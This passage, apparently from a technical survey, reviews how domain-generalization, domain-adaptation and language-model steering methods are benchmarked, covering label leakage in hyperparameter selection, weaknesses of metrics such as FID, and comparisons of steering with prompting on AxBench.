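*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine ways of training an image classifier for a domain absent from its training data. One was ordinary training, which pools the training domains and minimises the average error. Another was a later version of CORAL that penalises differences between the domains' feature means and covariances during training, whereas the original transformed the features once.

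They tested 20 random combinations of settings for every method on each test domain, across seven datasets, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They chose the settings in three ways: on held-out pictures from the training domains, on a training domain left out for the purpose, or on the test domain itself, which a real user couldn't do. The table gives average accuracy for four of the methods. DANN is the kind of alignment that Zhao and colleagues tested, in which a second network is trained to predict the domain.

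| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on a left-out domain | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD penalty | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |

CORAL scored highest of the nine methods in the first column, at 67.2%, but this was only 0.2 points above ordinary training. No method beat ordinary training by more than a point in any column. Changing how settings were chosen made a 5.1-point difference to ordinary training's score, mostly because of one artificial dataset of coloured digits. Without that dataset, the difference is about 2 points, still larger than CORAL's lead.

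Their ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets, including Office-Home (67.5% against 65.5%), partly because they used a larger network and stronger data augmentation than most earlier papers. The comparison shows that better ordinary training can help as much as a specialised method, but not that the earlier methods were useless.

Some of those datasets have artificial shifts, such as rotated digits. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or photographs from a new wildlife camera. They could run CORAL on nine, and it scored below ordinary training on seven. The gap was small on satellite images (31.7% against 32.3%) but large on molecules, where average precision fell from 27.2% to 17.9%. On the tissue slides CORAL scored 10.8 points lower, but repeated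 runs of either method varied by 6 to 8 points.

CORAL's largest gain was on toxic comments, where accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 56.0% to 65.6%. Koh and colleagues attribute this gain to their implementation, which also showed the model more examples from minority groups. The remaining gain was 1.8 points on the wildlife photographs.

The theorem on class proportions predicts harm when domains contain the classes in different proportions. That may explain the result on the molecules, but the mix of animals presumably differs between cameras too, and CORAL helped there. CORAL's inventors designed it to use unlabelled target data, but it had none in either audit, so it could only align the training domains with each other.

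### Choosing settings without target labels

Domain adaptation supplies that data, and here matching does help. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested methods from 20 papers on 19 tasks, with 100 random tries at the settings for each method and task. The table shows accuracy when they used target labels to pick the best settings:

| Method | Digits on new backgrounds | Office31 | OfficeHome |
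|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.7% | 81.3% | 62.6% |
| CORAL | 69.6% | 83.2% | 63.2% |
| MMD | 72.4% | 85.1% | 65.0% |
| DANN | 93.8% | 86.7% | 65.7% |
| Best method for that dataset | 95.9% | 88.7% | 69.8% |

CORAL gains 12 points on the digits but less than 2 on the everyday objects in the other two datasets. The best method on OfficeHome trains the network to confuse fewer classes in its predictions on the target domain, without matching feature statistics.

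Published results had made the newer methods look much better than this. On the OfficeHome task with the largest gap, papers from 2021 reported an average lead over DANN of 20.3 points, while Musgrave and colleagues found 7.9. They point out that researchers seldom rerun the older methods, so the same poorly tuned score can be copied from one paper to the next for years.

The larger problem is that researchers often tune these methods with target labels, which a real user doesn't have. Musgrave and colleagues checked the code behind 35 papers and found that 33 used target labels in some form to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Six papers described using a method that doesn't need labels, but the code for five of them used the labels anyway.

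One label-free rule, information maximisation, prefers models that are confident about each picture but spread their predictions over many classes. Averaged over 11 tasks, the best available model reached 82.6%. The model this rule picked reached 68.7%, which is worse than the roughly 71.5% for no adaptation at all. (The last figure comes from slightly different test pictures, but this is unlikely to reverse the order.)

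The results are better if the user has already chosen a method and only needs to choose its settings. For CORAL, four label-free rules lost between 4.6 and 13.8 points on average compared with using the labels. Even the smallest of these losses is larger than CORAL's advantage over no adaptation, which was about 2.4 points on the same 11 tasks. The 4.6 figure is also optimistic, because Musgrave and colleagues built that rule by reversing another one after seeing that the original rule picked bad models.

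Later audits disagree about how well this problem can be solved. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) ranks eight label-free selection rules on a million saved models and again criticizes most papers for using target labels to select models. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) calls the choice of settings a key challenge for every algorithm in the field. *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports more encouraging results. Its label-free measures found settings that beat hand-tuned ones for four popular methods, though that is an easier test than coming close to the best settings.

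### When a method optimises its own score

The rule that Musgrave and colleagues reversed shows how selecting models by a statistic can fail. *Tune it the Right Way* (2021) proposed the rule, which measures how densely the target features cluster, on the theory that a good classifier groups similar pictures together. But a network that maps every picture to the same point also gets an excellent score. On all six Office31 tasks, the rule picked a model with 3.2% accuracy, the same as guessing among 31 classes.

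The FID, the usual score for image generators, has a similar weakness. It compares the features of real and generated pictures by

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|^2+\text{tr}\Big(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1-2\big(\Sigma_0^{1/2}\Sigma_1\Sigma_0^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

This equals the mean squared distance that the activations move under MiMiC, the covariance-matching map that moves them least. Any method that matches the mean and covariance of those features therefore gets a perfect FID of zero, whatever else it does. In the earlier two-channel example, the maps $S$ and $-S$ would both score zero despite giving opposite results.

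While working on StyleGAN2, the version of StyleGAN without droplet artifacts, Karras and colleagues found two generators of cat pictures with the same FID of 8.53, even though one produced recognisable cats more often. The better generator had a path length of 387, compared with 924 for the other.

They blame the FID's features more than its formula. The FID uses a network trained to recognise objects, and Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that such networks rely more on texture than on shape. These networks tend to classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues made these pictures with style transfer. A generator that gets the fur right but the legs wrong can therefore have a good FID. The same bias probably helps the Gatys method, which needs features that respond to texture.

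In steering, the equivalent mistake is to test a vector with a classifier applied to the steered activations. Adding $\alpha v$ to an activation always raises its score along $v$ by $\alpha\|v\|^2$, even if the text doesn't change. Classifying the text instead avoids this, but the results can still be biased towards a method if the classifier and the method share training data, as was the case with Makarov's main toxicity classifier.

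### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the first large comparison of steering with prompting and finetuning. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from a public list of sparse autoencoder features. For each one, they collected 72 replies from GPT-4o mini that included the concept and 72 ordinary replies from Gemma-2, the model they steered. They used these replies to train the methods that need training data.

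The steered model then answered 10 everyday instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. Each reply's score was the harmonic mean of its concept, instruction and fluency ratings, the same measure Xenos and colleagues later used. A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, so a method can't score well just by mentioning the concept constantly. Five of the instructions were used to choose the strength for each concept, and the other five to calculate the final score.

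| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (finetuning that edits activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (finetuning with a few added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting meant asking another model to write an instruction for the concept and putting it before the user's request. Prompting improved a lot with the larger model, while the difference of means didn't improve. If this trend continues, tests on small models understate how well prompting works on current ones.

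The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept, with a score of 0.94 where 0.5 is guessing, but it failed at steering. The linear probe was just as good at detection and even worse at steering. The same gap between detecting a concept and changing it appears in studies of layer choice.

The training data may have put the difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote all the replies with the concept, and Gemma wrote all the replies without it, in response to different instructions. The vector therefore also contains the difference between the two models' writing. Subtracting the average over many concepts would cancel this difference, because GPT-4o mini wrote the examples for every concept. This may be partly why Xenos and colleagues got better results on AxBench with the grand mean than with a plain difference of means.

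### Has steering caught up with prompting?

On AxBench, prompting still beat contrastive covariance steering, which builds its vector from statistics, on all three models. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports a much smaller gap to prompting on four sizes of Gemma with RePS, which instead trains the vector on pairs of better and worse replies. When the aim was to keep a concept out of the replies, RePS also withstood user attacks that broke the same ban written as a prompt.

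The highest score on Gemma-2-2B is 1.015, which Jin and colleagues report for FLAS. The AxBench paper reports 0.71 for prompting. These scores come from separate experiments, so the lead is uncertain. FLAS is also a trained network, so its score is weak evidence for matching statistics.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because it relied on poor labels for their features. They relabelled the features using tags from Stack Exchange questions and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Steering then scored close to the LoRA result from the AxBench paper, but still below prompting.

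The comparison with LoRA favors feature steering. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag on each site, whereas LoRA was trained on AxBench concepts that hadn't been selected this way. The concepts they kept were also easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. The experiment shows that some features steer well, but a user who needs a particular concept may not find such a feature for it.

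Outside AxBench, however, Xenos and colleagues' method beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. But each prompt was a single short instruction, while they tuned the steering for each concept. On Gemma-2-9B, the truthfulness prompt lowered the score from 79.5 without intervention to 71.9. A better prompt could at least have matched the unprompted score.

### What readers notice

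Most of these scores come from language models acting as judges. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) used human raters in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They built style vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments and added them at every layer of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Each of 190 participants read the replies to one of 19 prompts, for six emotions at eight strengths. Participants rated each reply from 0 to 7 on how strongly it expressed each emotion and how easy it was to understand.

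| Target emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at the highest strength | Correlation with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.99 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.97 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.97 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.81 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.76 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.16 |

Raters noticed the steering for every emotion except surprise. Texts stayed easy to understand up to a steering strength of about 0.15, then got harder to follow, especially for disgust and surprise. Individual raters disagreed a lot. For the five emotions where they noticed the steering, a single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.24 to 0.43 (1 is perfect), while the average of ten raters' scores had a reliability of 0.71 to 0.87.

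The last column compares the readers with an automatic emotion classifier. The average of 0.776 measures agreement about emotional intensity, although the abstract describes it as agreement about text quality. Each correlation uses just eight points, one average per strength. Two scores that both rise with the strength will correlate highly even if they disagree about individual texts. The correlations support using a classifier to test whether steering works on average, but they give little evidence of how well it scores any single reply.

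Readers also noticed more side effects than the classifier detected. When Diallo and colleagues steered towards anger, readers saw more disgust and sadness as well. The classifier's disgust score also rose, from 0.2 to just over 0.5, but in general its scores for emotions other than the target stayed level or fell as steering got stronger. Diallo and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how people and models perceive emotion. But the classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, so as one emotion approaches certainty the others must fall. The vector may well carry some general unpleasantness that such a classifier can only partly measure.

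In a smaller check, 23 people rated 296 replies from Xenos and colleagues' AxBench experiment. They ranked the five methods in the same order as the automatic judge, although the judge was stricter about fluency. But Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge gave some replies 0 points for matching the requested topic when they clearly did match it.

Neither human study included prompted replies. Diallo and colleagues present the strength setting as finer control than a prompt can give, but their design can't test this. Testing it would require a second group of texts generated with prompts such as "sound slightly annoyed" and "sound furious".

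### What a fair steering test needs

The steering strength must be chosen on different prompts from those used for the final score. Suppose all 14 strengths in AxBench were equally good and chance moved each one's average score by about 0.1. If these errors were independent, the best-looking strength would score about 0.17 too high on the prompts used to pick it, which is large compared with difference-of-means steering's score of 0.24. Wu and colleagues avoided this bias by splitting the instructions, though five instructions are few for choosing among 14 strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 and repeated the split many times.

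A fair test should also compare methods at equal effect. The same strength can push the model much harder with one vector than with another, and the method that pushes harder will usually show more of the concept and do more damage. Wu and colleagues plot how well the model includes the concept against how well it still follows instructions, across all strengths. At every level of instruction following, the model includes the concept best with ReFT-r1. Makarov likewise compares perplexity at equal toxicity. Comparisons at equal strength are still useful for someone who wants to replace one map with another without retuning, and Makarov's equivalence tests of CHaRS covered that case.

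Finally, steering experiments need a prompting baseline. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) includes one in all its experiments, on the advice of AxBench's first author. The prompt should be tuned as much as the vector. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave ordinary training the same 20 tuning attempts as every other method, most of the specialised methods' lead disappeared. An equally fair test of steering would try as many prompts as steering strengths, and use the same held-out instructions to choose the best prompt and the best strength.
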